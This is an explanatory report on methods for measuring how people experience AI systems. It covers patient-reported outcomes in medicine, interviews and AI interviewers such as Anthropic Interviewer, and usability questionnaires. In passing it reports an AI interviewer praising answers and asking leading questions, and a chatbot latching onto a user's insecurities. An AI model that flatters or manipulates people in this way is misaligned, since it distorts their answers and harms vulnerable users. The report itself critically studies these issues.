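PRO-TECT, a larger trial with survival as its main outcome, did not reproduce the earlier survival gain. Basch, Schrag and colleagues (2025, *Symptom monitoring with electronic patient-reported outcomes during cancer treatment*) randomly assigned 52 cancer practices to weekly symptom surveys or usual care and enrolled 1,191 patients. The hazard ratio was 0.99 (confidence interval 0.83 to 1.17).

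PRO-TECT is the better test of survival because it was larger, covered many practices and was designed to test it. It doesn't quite exclude a benefit as large as the earlier one, since the earlier estimate of 0.83 is at the very edge of its interval. PRO-TECT's patients could be taking targeted drugs or immunotherapy, while the New York patients were starting chemotherapy, but nobody has shown that this explains why the results differed.

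The surveys did have other benefits. The median time before patients' physical function deteriorated was 12.6 months in the survey group and 8.5 months under usual care. Patients in the survey group also made fewer emergency visits in the first year, averaging 1.02 compared with 1.30 under usual care. Patients knew whether they were filling in surveys, and those who felt looked after may have rated their own health more generously. The difference in emergency visits is harder to explain that way.

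Similar programmes have had mixed results. In the review *Examining the Effectiveness of Electronic Patient-Reported Outcomes in People With Cancer*, seven of the 14 papers that reported effects on symptoms found a benefit after five to six months or six cycles of chemotherapy. In one trial it covers, by Absolom and colleagues, patients who reported symptoms felt physically better at 6 and 12 weeks but not at 18 weeks.

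PRO-TECT's patients completed 91.5% of their weekly surveys, although they were seriously ill. They had a reason to answer, because a nurse could call them if they reported a problem, whereas chatbot users usually get nothing in return for pressing a thumbs-down button.

### When people's standards change

A patient may have changed a great deal even if she rates her fatigue 6 out of 10 both before and after treatment. Psychologists use the term "response shift" for a change in the standards behind a person's answers. In 1999 the health researchers Mirjam Sprangers and Carolyn Schwartz described three forms of it. In recalibration, people use the scale differently, so that after a bout of severe exhaustion, fatigue they once rated 6 feels like a 3. In reprioritisation, their priorities change, for instance when they come to care more about family than work. In reconceptualisation, a word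 changes meaning for them, for instance when "health" comes to include peace of mind.

Recalibration makes scores hard to compare over time because it can hide a real decline or improvement. One remedy is to ask patients after treatment to rate again how they were before it, so that both ratings use the same standard, though this again depends on memory. A randomised comparison group helps if both groups' standards shift equally, but a treatment that works may itself raise patients' expectations.

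A change of priorities is harder to dismiss as error. If a man who can no longer run comes to love swimming and reports that his life is as good as before, he may be right.

A related puzzle is the disability paradox. The sociologist Gary Albrecht and the anthropologist Patrick Devlieger interviewed 153 people with disabilities and reported in 1999 that just over half of those with moderate to serious disabilities described their quality of life as good or excellent, far better than outsiders expected. Many interviewees attributed a good life to their relationships and to a balance of body, mind and spirit. An observer who notices only the disability is likely to overlook both.

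Some philosophers and economists worry that such reports reflect lowered expectations. That may be true of some people, but it isn't a reason to replace their answers with an outsider's guess, which has errors of its own. The choice between the two matters when health economists ask the public to value states of health that few of them have lived in. Problems can also remain when someone gives a high rating. A woman can be content with her life and still be unable to enter her local library because it has no ramp.

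Both effects are likely among users of AI systems. People who get used to quick, fluent answers may give this year's much better assistant the same four stars as last year's. A blind user who is satisfied with a chatbot may never have had one that describes images properly. Because answers about specific events depend less on personal standards, evaluators can ask what the user tried to do, what went wrong, and what they had to ask another person for, as well as how satisfied they are overall.

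### PROMs in trials of medical AI

Trials of medical AI are the most likely place to find these methods applied to AI. In *The role of patient-reported outcome measures in trials of artificial intelligence*, Pearce, Cruz Rivera and colleagues (2023) searched the public register ClinicalTrials.gov and found 627 trials of AI health technologies registered up to September 2022. In 152 of them (24%), the investigators planned to use at least one measure that patients complete.

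That count includes PREMs, usability questionnaires and visual analogue scales. Pearce and colleagues also report that 7% of the AI trials used a PROM as an endpoint, compared with 27% of all trials registered from 2007 to 2013. The 7% is hard to reconcile with their own table. At most 54 of the 152 trials could have relied only on the other kinds of measure, which leaves at least 98 with a PROM, or 16% of all the AI trials. Medical AI trials therefore seem to use PROMs less often than medical trials in general, but by a smaller margin than the reported figures suggest. The gap may be wider today than this comparison with older trials indicates, since PROMs have probably become more common in medicine generally.

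Investigators included a patient-completed measure in 54% of trials of systems for patients, but in only 8% of trials of systems for health-care providers. They included one in 49% of trials of systems for treatment and 6% of trials of systems for diagnosis. Some of this difference is reasonable, because a program that helps a doctor spot polyps may change nothing the patient can feel for years. But software that recommends treatments to a doctor also affects the patient, and investigators who ask only the doctor will miss that effect.

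Pearce and colleagues found very few trials with a questionnaire designed to assess whether patients could use or accept the AI system itself. Only nine of the 627 trials had published results, so most of these figures reflect plans. The search also ended two months before ChatGPT was released, so the 14 chatbot trials among the 152 are weak evidence of how researchers study today's systems.

### What AI evaluators can borrow

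The easiest thing to copy from medicine is the order of work, which requires neither a regulator nor a large budget. The shop can interview customers until they stop raising new complaints, then write a frustration questionnaire and test the draft on a few more customers. It might learn that people forgive a long wait but not being offered a voucher again after they have declined it.

A threshold for the smallest change in ratings that users notice would also help AI developers. When an average satisfaction rating rises from 4.1 to 4.2, the developer usually doesn't know whether users noticed a difference. The developer could have the same people rate both versions and say whether the newer one is better, worse or about the same, then see how large a difference in ratings goes with "better".

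Patients' expectations can affect the results of medical trials, and users' expectations can affect AI evaluations in the same way. The FDA recommends trials in which neither patients nor staff know who is getting which treatment, and Morabito and colleagues found that what people read about a model affected their opinion of it. Hiding a model's name is often easier than disguising a surgical device, but evaluators can't hide whether a person has an AI assistant at all, which was the comparison in METR's trials.

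FDA's rule on proxies suggests a limit on what AI judges can report. A model that reads the kettle buyer's transcript can count how often she repeated her order number. But if it rates her frustration 7 out of 10, it is inferring a feeling it can't observe, as a parent does when rating a baby's pain.

The most obvious difference between the two fields is the speed of change. *Update on FDA's COA Qualification Program, ISTAND Program, and Patient-Focused Drug Development*, by FDA staff Reasner, Sekar and Bent (2026), describes how a measure can win the agency's general approval for a stated use. The review stages take 3, 6 and 10 months, a total of 19 months, not including the research. The programme had 67 projects at the end of 2025 and received two full submissions that year. METR, by contrast, began a new trial within months because the tools had improved so much.

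A change of model is a smaller obstacle than it seems, because the same questionnaire can be used for successive products. Doctors use the same pain scale for old drugs and new ones. A good set of questions about frustration should likewise still work after a change of model, although researchers will need to collect new results. The questionnaire becomes incomplete when the system starts doing new kinds of things. One written when chatbots only talked would have no item on whether the agent took an action that the user hadn't approved.

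Open-ended use is a deeper problem. A drug is meant to treat a stated condition, so its developers can interview people who have it, but a chatbot may help with a tax letter, a bereavement and a broken spreadsheet within an hour. If evaluators average ratings of five different uses, a 5-point gain in the only use a person cares about adds only 1 point to the average. A single overall question avoids this, but the FDA rarely accepts one as evidence for a claim about a broad concept, because the answer doesn't show what improved.

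Medical researchers often combine a general questionnaire with one for the specific disease, and the FDA discusses personalised endpoints for illnesses that affect people differently. An AI evaluator could similarly ask users at the start what they want to achieve, and later ask how far they got. The evaluator would still need to check accuracy separately, just as doctors don't use a questionnaire to find out whether a tumour has shrunk.

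The last difference is in incentives. FDA's guidance isn't binding, and companies can seek approval for many drugs without a PROM. But a company that wants a drug's label to say that patients feel less tired has to convince FDA with evidence, so it has a reason to pay for years of interviews and testing. A developer can call a general-purpose chatbot more helpful without submitting such evidence. Large customers could create a similar incentive by asking for it before they buy.

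## Interviews and observation, with human and AI interviewers

The designers of a medical questionnaire interview patients first, because nobody can write a question about a problem they have never heard of. AI evaluators face the same difficulty. A shop's managers can see how long each customer's chat with its AI system lasted, but not why a customer who got her refund has stopped buying from them. To find out, researchers talk to people, watch them use the system, or ask them to keep a diary. This is qualitative research, which relies mainly on what people say and do rather than on numbers.

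### Choosing people and questioning them

Interviewers usually choose people who are likely to have something to tell them, which is called purposive sampling. They can rarely do enough interviews for a random sample to resemble the population, as a pollster's does. If the shop interviews fifteen customers, it might include several who gave up halfway, a few who asked for a human, one who uses a screen reader and one who is still learning English, since a random fifteen might include none of these.

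Most user researchers hold semi-structured interviews, in which a guide sets the main questions and the interviewer improvises the rest. In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) used such a guide to ask university students how they seek help with their studies. The guide had six open questions for each situation, with suggested follow-ups. The questions moved from a particular experience to the student's feelings about it, and then to general reflections.

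The main advantage of an interview over a form is that the interviewer can ask follow-up questions. *Conversations at Scale* (Geiecke and Jaravel, 2025) draws a short set of rules for these questions from the work of the sociologists Mario Small and Jessica Calarco. The interviewer lets people raise topics themselves, never suggests an answer, asks one question at a time, and prefers specific events to generalisations. For example, "What happened after you gave it your order number?" follows these rules, while "Was the agent frustrating?" breaks them by suggesting an answer.

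### Watching people and asking for diaries

People can't report what they didn't notice, so researchers also watch them use the system, ideally on a task of their own. In a think-aloud session, the person says what they are thinking as they go. A customer might say "I don't know if it saw my photo" and upload the photo again. The shop's records would show two uploads but not the reason for the second.

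The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in the 1980s that voicing thoughts slows people down but otherwise changes their thinking little, whereas having to explain themselves can change how they do the task. Researchers therefore say "keep talking" during the task and ask "why did you do that?" afterwards. Thinking aloud may work less well with chatbots, because it is hard to type one sentence while speaking another. People may also be more patient with a system when someone is watching.

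In a diary study, participants make a short note each time they use a system, over days or weeks. Someone who uses an assistant for office work could record what they asked, whether they used the answer, and whether it later turned out to be wrong. Diaries can include mistakes that people discover after an observation session would have ended, such as an error in a tax letter found a month later. They also rely less on memory than interviews do. But people tire of writing entries, and recording each answer may lead them to check answers they would otherwise have trusted.

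### From an answer to a test

Suppose an interviewer asks the kettle buyer what happened after she gave her order number. "It offered me a voucher and I said no," she says. "Then it offered it again, so I started taking screenshots." The interview guide has no question about screenshots, but the interviewer asks what they were for, and she says, "In case they said later that I'd agreed to it."

The researcher divides the answer into passages and gives each one a code, a short label for what it is about. Codes that belong together across interviews form a theme. Perhaps another customer photographed the refund message with her phone, and a third asked for an email that never came. The theme might then be that customers don't trust the shop to stick to what the agent told them. From the codes, an evaluator can write criteria to test:

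| What the customer said | Code | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| "I said no. Then it offered it again" | Repeats an offer after a refusal | The agent doesn't repeat an offer that the customer has declined, unless the customer asks about it |
| "In case they said later that I'd agreed to it" | Keeps her own evidence | Before the chat ends, the agent states the outcome and sends the customer a copy |

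The evaluator could now run 100 test conversations in which the customer declines a voucher, and count those that contain a second offer. A database check like the one in τ-bench would pass any conversation with the right refund, whether or not it contained a second offer. Someone still has to decide whether "Are you sure? The voucher is worth $70" counts as a second offer. The researcher may also have misread the answer, since some people take screenshots of everything, so the evaluator should show the criteria to a few customers.

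### Do two coders agree?

To check that a code doesn't depend on one person's reading, a second researcher codes some of the passages independently. The simplest measure is the percentage on which they agree, but it can mislead. When two coders in Guven and colleagues' study scored how relevant students' answers were, they gave the same score 93% of the time. Yet Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that allows for chance, was only 0.37:

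α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two coders read 100 answers and each labels five as off topic, with only two in common. They disagree about six answers, so they agree on 94%. Random pairs drawn from their 200 labels would differ about 9.5% of the time, so alpha is 1 − 6/9.5, or 0.37. Alpha is low because the coders agree that most answers are on topic but mostly disagree about which ones are off topic.

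It was harder to judge how specific the answers were. The coders gave the same score on only 53% of answers, but were within one point of each other on 94%. Alpha was 0.65, just under the 0.667 that researchers conventionally require even for tentative conclusions.

Low agreement often means that a code's definition is vague, and coders can rewrite it and try again. Some qualitative researchers reject agreement statistics because they see interpretation as the researcher's contribution and don't expect two people to read an interview alike. That is reasonable for an essay about customers' lives, but if a code will become a pass-or-fail criterion, two evaluators have to be able to apply it in the same way.

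### When to stop, and what not to count

Like the designers of medical questionnaires, user researchers usually stop interviewing at saturation. How soon they reach it depends on how finely they categorize the answers. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration*, counted the distinct needs that homeowners mentioned when discussing windows and doors. Sets of 24 AI-led interviews yielded about 112 needs on average, and all 139 interviews yielded 238, so 24 interviews were far too few to reach saturation. But the list has separate entries for "affordable" options, a "cost-effective solution" and "cost-efficient" replacements, which most people would merge. With broader categories, the researchers would have reached saturation much sooner.

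Small samples can also miss rare problems. If a problem affects a share p of customers, the chance that it comes up at least once in n interviews is 1 − (1 − p)^n, assuming that the researcher picks people at random and everyone affected mentions it. Fifteen interviews have a 79% chance of revealing a problem that affects 10% of customers, but only a 26% chance of revealing one that affects 2%. Purposive sampling improves the chance of finding problems that affect groups the researcher thought to include.

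Interviews are a poor way to find out how common a problem is. If six of the shop's fifteen interviewees kept screenshots, the shop can't conclude that 40% of its customers do, because it chose people who were likely to have had trouble. The other nine may also have kept screenshots and not mentioned it. To find out how many customers do, the shop would have to ask a representative sample directly.

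Interviews are good at revealing the different reasons behind similar answers. In Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026), *AI Conversational Interviewing*, 571 people in Germany talked to an AI interviewer about migration and then filled in a standard questionnaire. Supporters of the SPD and FDP parties were fairly close on an 11-point scale of attitudes to immigration, averaging 5.2 and about 6.5 respectively. But social cohesion made up 19% of the topics SPD supporters raised, compared with 9% for FDP supporters. People may also give an AI system the same rating for different reasons. If two people give a chatbot three stars, one because it is slow and the other because it invented a legal case, a developer would need to fix a different problem for each of them.

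### How Anthropic Interviewer works

Deng and colleagues estimate that professional interviewers cost about $300 an hour at market rates, and someone then has to code the transcripts. Several research groups and companies therefore use language models to conduct the interviews.

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, built a tool called Anthropic Interviewer because its usage records showed what people asked Claude to do, but far less about how Claude's answers affected them. Researchers set the goals of a study, Claude drafts an interview guide, and the researchers revise it. Claude then interviews each participant in their own language and adapts its follow-up questions to their answers. Afterward, the tool looks for themes and picks out quotations, which researchers check and interpret.

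For the first run, Anthropic (2025) recruited 1,250 professionals through crowdwork platforms: 1,000 from a general range of occupations, 125 scientists and 125 people in creative jobs. The interviews lasted 10 to 15 minutes. In an accompanying survey, 86% of the general group said AI saved them time.

Some answers suggest what an evaluation should measure. Trust and reliability were the main barrier in 79% of the interviews with scientists, and one mathematician said that the work took about as long as before once the time spent checking the AI's output was counted. An evaluator who times only the AI's part of the job would miss that checking time.

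Anthropic also compared what people said with what Claude users did. In the interviews, 65% of participants described AI's main role as working with them on a task, and 35% said it mainly did tasks for them. In an earlier analysis of Claude conversations, the corresponding figures were 47% and 49%. Anthropic suggests that the two groups may have differed, that people may rework Claude's output after the chat ends, or that they may see their use as more collaborative than it is.

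Another, simpler possibility is that the first comparison counts people and the second counts tasks. If nine people each work through one task with Claude and a tenth person hands over eleven tasks, 90% of the people collaborate with Claude, but only 45% of the tasks are collaborative. The gap is therefore weak evidence that participants misdescribed their habits.

### Interviews with 80,508 Claude users

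In December 2025 Anthropic invited people with Claude accounts to take part in a much larger study, and 80,508 people from 159 countries did so within a week, in 70 languages. *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports the results. Claude asked people what they would want from AI if they could wave a magic wand, whether AI had ever brought them closer to that, and how AI might develop in ways that went against what they wanted.

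Eighty-one percent said that AI had taken such a step. The most common concern was unreliability, such as invented facts or the burden of checking answers, which 27% named. Jobs and the economy came next, at 22%. Smaller groups complained that AI was too restricted (12%) or too agreeable (11%).

Follow-up questions changed what people appeared to want. Many began by asking for help with work, and Claude then asked what that would make possible. Some people who had wanted to automate their emails turned out to want more time with their families. A worker in Colombia said AI had made it possible one Tuesday to "cook with my mother instead of finishing tasks". Claude finally classed 11% of participants as wanting free time above all and 19%, the largest category, as wanting to do better work.

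An evaluator who stopped at the first answer would measure the wrong thing for some of these users. A tool that helps someone write twice as many emails doesn't get them home earlier if their manager then assigns twice as much work. Half of the participants mentioned saving time as a benefit, but nearly a fifth worried that they would lose it again to checking the AI's output or to rising expectations.

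The question itself encouraged this shift, though. People asked "what would that free you up to do?" are likely to name something other than the task they have just described. It is informative that they named their families, but the results don't show that people care more about family than about work, since doing better work was still the largest category.

### How far to trust these answers

The 81% counts people who said AI had "ever" taken a step towards what they want. One useful answer in two years of use would be enough, so the figure isn't a success rate. In a full transcript that one participant published as *anthropic research subject #80,508*, Claude asked a more leading version of the question. It asked the participant to describe "a time you've worked with AI that felt like a step toward that vision", which assumes that there was one.

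Who took part matters more. Anthropic acknowledges that these were active users who had found enough value in Claude to keep using it. People who had given up on AI because it was unreliable were unlikely to see the invitation. So the 81% is probably too high for everyone who has tried AI, and the 27% may be too low. Interviewing 80,508 people would limit chance error in either figure to about 0.3 percentage points if they had been chosen at random, but it doesn't correct for who took part.

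The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want* points out that the interviewer, Claude, was also a product of Anthropic, the company running the study. People may soften their criticism of Claude when Claude is interviewing them. In its report on the first run, Anthropic conceded that participants might have answered differently because an AI was questioning them about AI. In the published transcript, Claude also kept praising the answers, calling one "beautifully articulated". Interviewers normally avoid praise because it shows people which answers are welcome.

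The participant in *anthropic research subject #80,508* was still critical. When Claude asked at the end whether it had missed anything, the participant described confiding in a chatbot during a stressful period. The chatbot had latched on to the participant's insecurities, and the participant took several days to recover. None of the main questions was about mental health, so a form that covered only those topics would probably have missed this.

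Claude asked about people's hopes first, then asked specifically for concerns that ran against those hopes. These questions could have produced one of the study's main findings, that the same people often see both the benefit and the harm. For example, people who valued emotional support from AI were three times as likely as others to worry about becoming dependent on it. Anthropic replies that the interview's structure should affect every topic about equally, and that this ratio instead ranged from 1.6 to 3.0 across topics.

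That reply is only partly convincing. If someone has just said they confide in AI, asking what could go wrong naturally leads them to think of dependence. Someone who hopes to earn more with AI has less reason to think next of losing their job, so the same question could affect some topics more than others. The reply also doesn't address whether starting with hopes made people more positive overall. Anthropic could test that by asking a random half of participants about their concerns first.

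Finally, Claude did the coding. Researchers can check a model's coding against people's, as Geiecke and Jaravel did by having both people and a model decide whether each transcript mentioned a given topic. The correlation between the model's decisions and people's was 84% of the correlation between two people's decisions, so a model can come close to a human coder on simple yes-or-no codes.

Even an accurate coder can produce misleading numbers if the categories are poor. Unreliability came up in 27% of answers to the question about concerns, but in 37% of interviews when Claude looked for it anywhere in the conversation. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) used the same interviews to rate changes in productivity from 1 to 7, where 1 meant less productive, 2 meant no change, and 3 to 7 all meant gains. The average of 5.1 is less impressive than it looks,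 because the midpoint of 4 is already an improvement. In 42% of the interviews, Claude found no clear indication either way. Anthropic notes that these figures depend on what people happened to mention and should be checked with surveys that ask directly.

### AI and human interviewers compared

Geiecke and Jaravel tested whether a model can match a trained interviewer. They recruited four interviewers who had or were finishing PhDs, and had them hold interviews face to face and by text chat. GPT-4o models held others by text and by voice. Eight doctoral students in sociology then graded the transcripts without being told which kind each one was. They compared each interview with what a human expert could have achieved with the same person, where 1 stood for the worst expert, 3 for an average one and 5 for the best:

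| Interview | Grade against an expert using text chat | Grade against an expert face to face |
|---|---|---|
| Human, face to face | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| AI, voice | 3.9 | 3.4 |
| AI, text | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| Human, text | 2.8 | 2.3 |

Each average rests on about 16 grades, so differences smaller than about 0.8 could be due to chance. The voice AI did about as well as human interviewers who met their interviewees in person, but the graders saw only transcripts, so they couldn't tell whether someone had hesitated or looked upset, or whether the interviewer had noticed. Human interviewers did worst in text chat, so comparing them with AI in that setting favors the AI.

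Guven and colleagues used that setting in a randomised experiment with 41 students. Their AI interviewer was a small model running on their own servers, which kept confidential answers away from outside companies. It took three seconds to produce a question, while human interviewers took 39. Both kinds of interview lasted about half an hour, but students interviewed by the AI answered 31 questions, compared with 14 for those interviewed by humans, and wrote 65% more in total.

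The answers were about equally specific, with average scores of 3.6 for the AI and 3.8 for humans, but the sample was too small to rule out a human advantage of up to 0.7 points. Five of the 20 students with an AI interviewer skipped questions, and none of the 21 with a human did. They may have found it easier to refuse a machine, or they may have grown tired of its questions. The researchers excluded the first day's four AI interviews from the comparison because the system repeated questions and in one case produced long irrelevant passages.

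Deng and colleagues set a higher bar by hiring professional interviewers. They also included a group who recorded spoken answers to fixed questions with no follow-ups:

| | Fixed questions | AI interviewer | Professional interviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 154 | 139 | 24 |
| Minutes each participant spoke | 4.3 | 8.1 | 11.3 |
| Needs found in 24 interviews | 76 | 112 | 109 |
| Cost per interview | $33 | $33 | $163 |
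| Needs found in all interviews | 188 | 238 | 109 |

The comparison between AI interviews and fixed questions is more reliable, because the researchers randomly assigned participants to those two groups but recruited the 24 people for the professional interviews separately. A model also extracted the needs, and near-duplicates inflate all the totals. Still, the AI found about as many needs per interview as the professionals did, at a fifth of the cost. People sounded more positive, energetic and assertive when they spoke to a human, so an evaluator who wants to know how a system makes people feel could miss some of that by using an AI interviewer.

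Longer answers aren't necessarily more useful. Deng and colleagues had a model predict how each participant would rate some advertisements. The model did no better with the AI-led interviews than with the answers to fixed questions.

### Where AI interviewers fall short

Participants often rate AI interviews highly, but the ratings come from people who finished them. After the first run of Anthropic Interviewer, 97.6% of participants rated their satisfaction 5 or higher out of 7. Wuttke and colleagues also counted dropouts. They assigned 1,039 people to interviews but could analyse only 571. A technical fault ruled out about a quarter of those assigned, and many others didn't finish, especially those who had to use voice. Those who finished found the AI interview more engaging than a questionnaire, yet many said they would choose the questionnaire next time. In the text interviews, answers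 grew shorter after about ten exchanges.

Some AI interviewers are weak at probing. In *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering*, 65% of 66 respondents said the AI kept the interview on topic, but only 20% said its follow-up questions helped them give more detail.

A new model can also change the interview. Wuttke and colleagues tried GPT-5, which OpenAI released shortly before their main study began, with the instructions they had written for GPT-4o. It asked too many questions and let the conversation wander, so they went back to GPT-4o. If a company repeats its interviews every year with its latest model and the answers differ, it can't tell whether users' views have changed or only the interviewer has. It could keep the old model for some of the interviews and compare the answers.

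Researchers give conflicting advice about using AI interviewers for sensitive topics. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI voice interviewers, recommends them for subjects such as money and sexuality, where people may give a human interviewer a respectable-sounding answer. *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) warns against using AI as the only interviewer on sensitive topics. Both can be right, because people may tell an AI more but get a poor response if they become distressed. For interviews about meaning in life, Geiecke and Jaravel programmed their system to stop and show links to mental health services if an answer suggested depression.

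AI interviewers in these studies also worked only from what participants said or typed. Deng and colleagues' platform could record video, but the model didn't use it to choose questions. For now, a researcher may have to sit beside a customer to learn why she uploaded the same photo twice, since she might not think to mention it in an interview.

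## Questionnaires on satisfaction and usability

To find out how many customers photograph their refund messages, the shop can send several hundred people a questionnaire with the same wording and answer choices for everyone. It can then compare the results with last year's or another company's. But if the questionnaire has no question about repeated voucher offers, the shop may never hear about them.

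### The System Usability Scale

In *SUS*, Brooke recounts creating the System Usability Scale, the best-known usability questionnaire, in the mid-1980s. Brooke was testing office software at the computer maker Digital Equipment and had only about half an hour with each visiting customer. Twenty colleagues used 50 draft statements to rate two programs, one easy to use and one almost impossible to use. Brooke kept ten statements that drew strong agreement or disagreement and correlated closely with one another.

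People rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Odd-numbered statements are favourable and even-numbered ones unfavourable, so the scoring reverses the even ones:

score = 2.5 × [sum of (answer − 1) for odd items + sum of (5 − answer) for even items]

The kettle buyer might rate the shop's agent like this:

| Statement (shortened) | Her answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
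| 1. I would use it often | 2 | 1 |
| 2. It is needlessly complex | 3 | 2 |
| 3. It is easy to use | 4 | 3 |
| 4. I would need technical help | 1 | 4 |
| 5. Its functions fit together well | 3 | 2 |
| 6. It is too inconsistent | 4 | 1 |
| 7. Most people would learn it fast | 5 | 4 |
| 8. It is awkward | 4 | 1 |
| 9. I felt confident using it | 2 | 1 |
| 10. I had to learn a lot first | 1 | 4 |

Her 23 points give a score of 57.5, which is below the average of about 68 for other systems. The score isn't a percentage, although it ranges from 0 to 100. Brooke chose that range because managers would understand it more easily than one from 10 to 50, and because it would make improvements look bigger.

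Brooke warns against using single statements as a diagnosis, since only the total is meant to be informative. That warning applies to concluding from the user's answers that the agent is easy to learn but awkward. At Digital Equipment, video recordings of the sessions showed what had gone wrong.

HRI Scale Database's *System Usability Scale (SUS)* (2025) notes that Brooke's original 1996 chapter reported no test of reliability or validity. Other researchers tested these later. One found a correlation of 0.79 with a longer usability questionnaire, but SUS scores correlate only modestly with how well people perform their tasks.

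Brooke also cites research that found 8 to 12 users enough for a reliable result. That many may be able to distinguish a good system from a bad one, but not two similar ones. *GenAI-DBT* (2026), a pilot trial of software that teaches mindfulness skills, reports average scores of 69.5 for a web version, 76.7 for a chatbot and 73.4 for a generative AI platform. Only 42 people completed the trial, about 14 per group. With groups this small and scores as spread out as these, a difference of up to about 10 points could be due to chance.

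### When a low score isn't about the interface

None of the ten statements is about whether what the system tells people is true. This mattered little for office software in the 1980s, but a chatbot can be pleasant to use and still give people false information.

In *Evaluating Generative AI in the Lab*, Park, Dillmann and colleagues (2026) looked back on four of their own laboratory studies. In one, people used an in-car assistant running on GPT-4o and then rated it on the System Usability Scale. Follow-up interviews indicated that invented answers and delays had often influenced the ratings more than the interface design had. In another, designers gave low ratings to a tool that turned scribbles into images, sometimes because the images made no sense.

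Park and colleagues conclude that usability scores may not reliably separate problems with an interface from the unpredictable behaviour of the model behind it. A driver has no reason to separate them, so a team that sees a low score may redesign the screen when the model is at fault, even though the score is a fair record of the driver's opinion. Park and colleagues therefore recommend interviewing people about their ratings and logging every invented answer and delay. The team could then check whether sessions without such problems also received low scores.

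### Questionnaires written for chatbots

Many researchers write their own questions instead. *ChatGPT and U(X)* (Seaborn, 2025) reviewed 64 studies of the experience of using ChatGPT. Of their 143 measures, 92% relied on self-report and 49% were new. Only 26% had been validated, and for another third the researchers didn't say whether they had been. More than a third of the reports also omitted which version of ChatGPT people had used. Results are hard to combine when studies use different, unvalidated questions and the model version is unknown.

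The Chatbot Usability Scale is a tested alternative. *A confirmatory factorial analysis of the Chatbot Usability Scale*, by Borsci, Schmettow and colleagues, describes it as a standard way to compare users' satisfaction after they talk to a chatbot. The 11-item version covers how easy the chatbot was to find, whether it kept track of the conversation, whether its answers seemed accurate, whether it warned of privacy issues, and how long it took to reply.

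*Chatbot Usability Scale in Chinese Users* (Piao, 2026) tested a Chinese translation of the scale. Participants completed assigned tasks with chatbots, such as asking an online shop's assistant about membership benefits, and rated each chatbot immediately afterwards. The analysis used 438 ratings of ten chatbots by 214 people. Response time averaged 4.1 out of 5 and privacy 2.8, a difference that a single total would hide. But some participants were unsure what the privacy statement meant, so the low privacy score may partly reflect confusion.

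Cronbach's alpha, which measures whether answers rise and fall together, was 0.92. But Piao didn't compare the scale with an established usability questionnaire. *Unleashing the potential of Turkish chatbots* compares a Turkish version with a short general usability questionnaire and reports close agreement.

Piao also discarded questionnaires that people completed in under five minutes, to exclude careless answers. The average time in the pilot study was only five minutes and twenty seconds, so this rule probably removed many people who were quick but not careless.

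Other new questionnaires measure the user's relationship with an assistant. Liebherr and Ali (2025) validated 12 questions about dependency on language models, and *Development and validation of a scale assessing perceived trustworthiness* presents a scale for how much people trust the model they use most. Banks (2025), in *Measuring Machine Companionship*, wrote statements for users of AI companions, such as "My connection with [Name] is its own reward". Expert review cut the 54 draft statements to 44. Banks then gave these to 467 people, who also pasted in two of their chats to show that they had a companion. Banks used statistical analysis to group the statements that people answered similarly, then tested the shortened scale on 249 more people.

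Such questionnaires may also help developers who replace one model with another. In a small case study of a journaling app, *Detecting Experiential Differences Between LLM Versions Using Psychometric Scales* (van der Maden, Okopnyi and colleagues, 2025) found signs that psychological scales can detect differences in how two LLM versions feel to users.

### Predicting whether people will use a system

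The information-systems researcher Fred Davis published the Technology Acceptance Model in 1989 to explain why people take up some computer systems and ignore others. The model starts from two beliefs about a system, its perceived usefulness and its perceived ease of use. Perceived usefulness is how much someone thinks the system would help them do their job better, and perceived ease of use is how little effort they expect it to take. Both affect whether they intend to use the system, which affects whether they actually use it. Systems that seem easier to use also seem more useful.

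Researchers measure each belief with several agree-or-disagree statements and then estimate its weight. In simplified form:

intention = a + b × usefulness + c × ease of use

If b is 0.6 and c is 0.2, intention rises three times as much with a one-point rise in perceived usefulness as with a one-point rise in perceived ease. Later versions of the model add influences such as colleagues' opinions and the availability of technical support.

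Respondents usually report their beliefs and their intention on the same form on the same day, so a good mood may raise all their ratings and make the links between beliefs and intention look stronger than they are. The model also relies on perceived usefulness, which can differ from actual usefulness. Developers in METR's study thought AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down, so their belief may explain why they kept using it but is poor evidence that they should.

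### A survey of seven assistants

Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, asked people to rate every AI assistant they had used in the past six months. They recruited through Reddit forums and professional networks in late 2025 and received 388 responses, 180 of them complete. The satisfaction ratings, from 1 to 5, come from a second wave of 237 people:

| Assistant | People who rated it | Average | 95% confidence interval |
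|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 45 | 3.80 | 3.50 to 4.10 |
| ChatGPT | 139 | 3.78 | 3.60 to 3.97 |
| DeepSeek | 40 | 3.78 | 3.51 to 4.04 |
| Gemini | 88 | 3.51 | 3.31 to 3.71 |
| Grok | 26 | 3.50 | 3.14 to 3.86 |
| Mistral | 19 | 3.32 | 2.72 to 3.92 |
| Llama | 21 | 2.95 | 2.39 to 3.52 |

Awan and colleagues found no statistically significant difference among the top three. They take this as a sign that perceived quality has converged, and that interface, price and content rules may now matter more to users than small gains on benchmarks.

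The data are too limited to support a conclusion that strong. With groups of this size, the true gap between Claude and ChatGPT could be about a third of a point in either direction. Awan and colleagues acknowledge that a five-point scale may also make real differences look smaller. In addition, the people who rated each product had chosen to use it, and those who disliked it may have stopped long before the survey.

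More than 80% of participants used at least two assistants, so Awan and colleagues could have analyzed the same answers better by comparing each person's ratings. Someone who gives Claude a 5 and ChatGPT a 4 prefers Claude, whether they rate generously or strictly. The tests instead treated each product's ratings as if they came from a separate group of people, which discards that information.

Nearly 80% of the participants used AI daily, and many were developers or students. Reddit users who volunteer for a survey about AI probably also know more about the alternatives than most users do. The results are therefore weak evidence about people who use ChatGPT only once a month.

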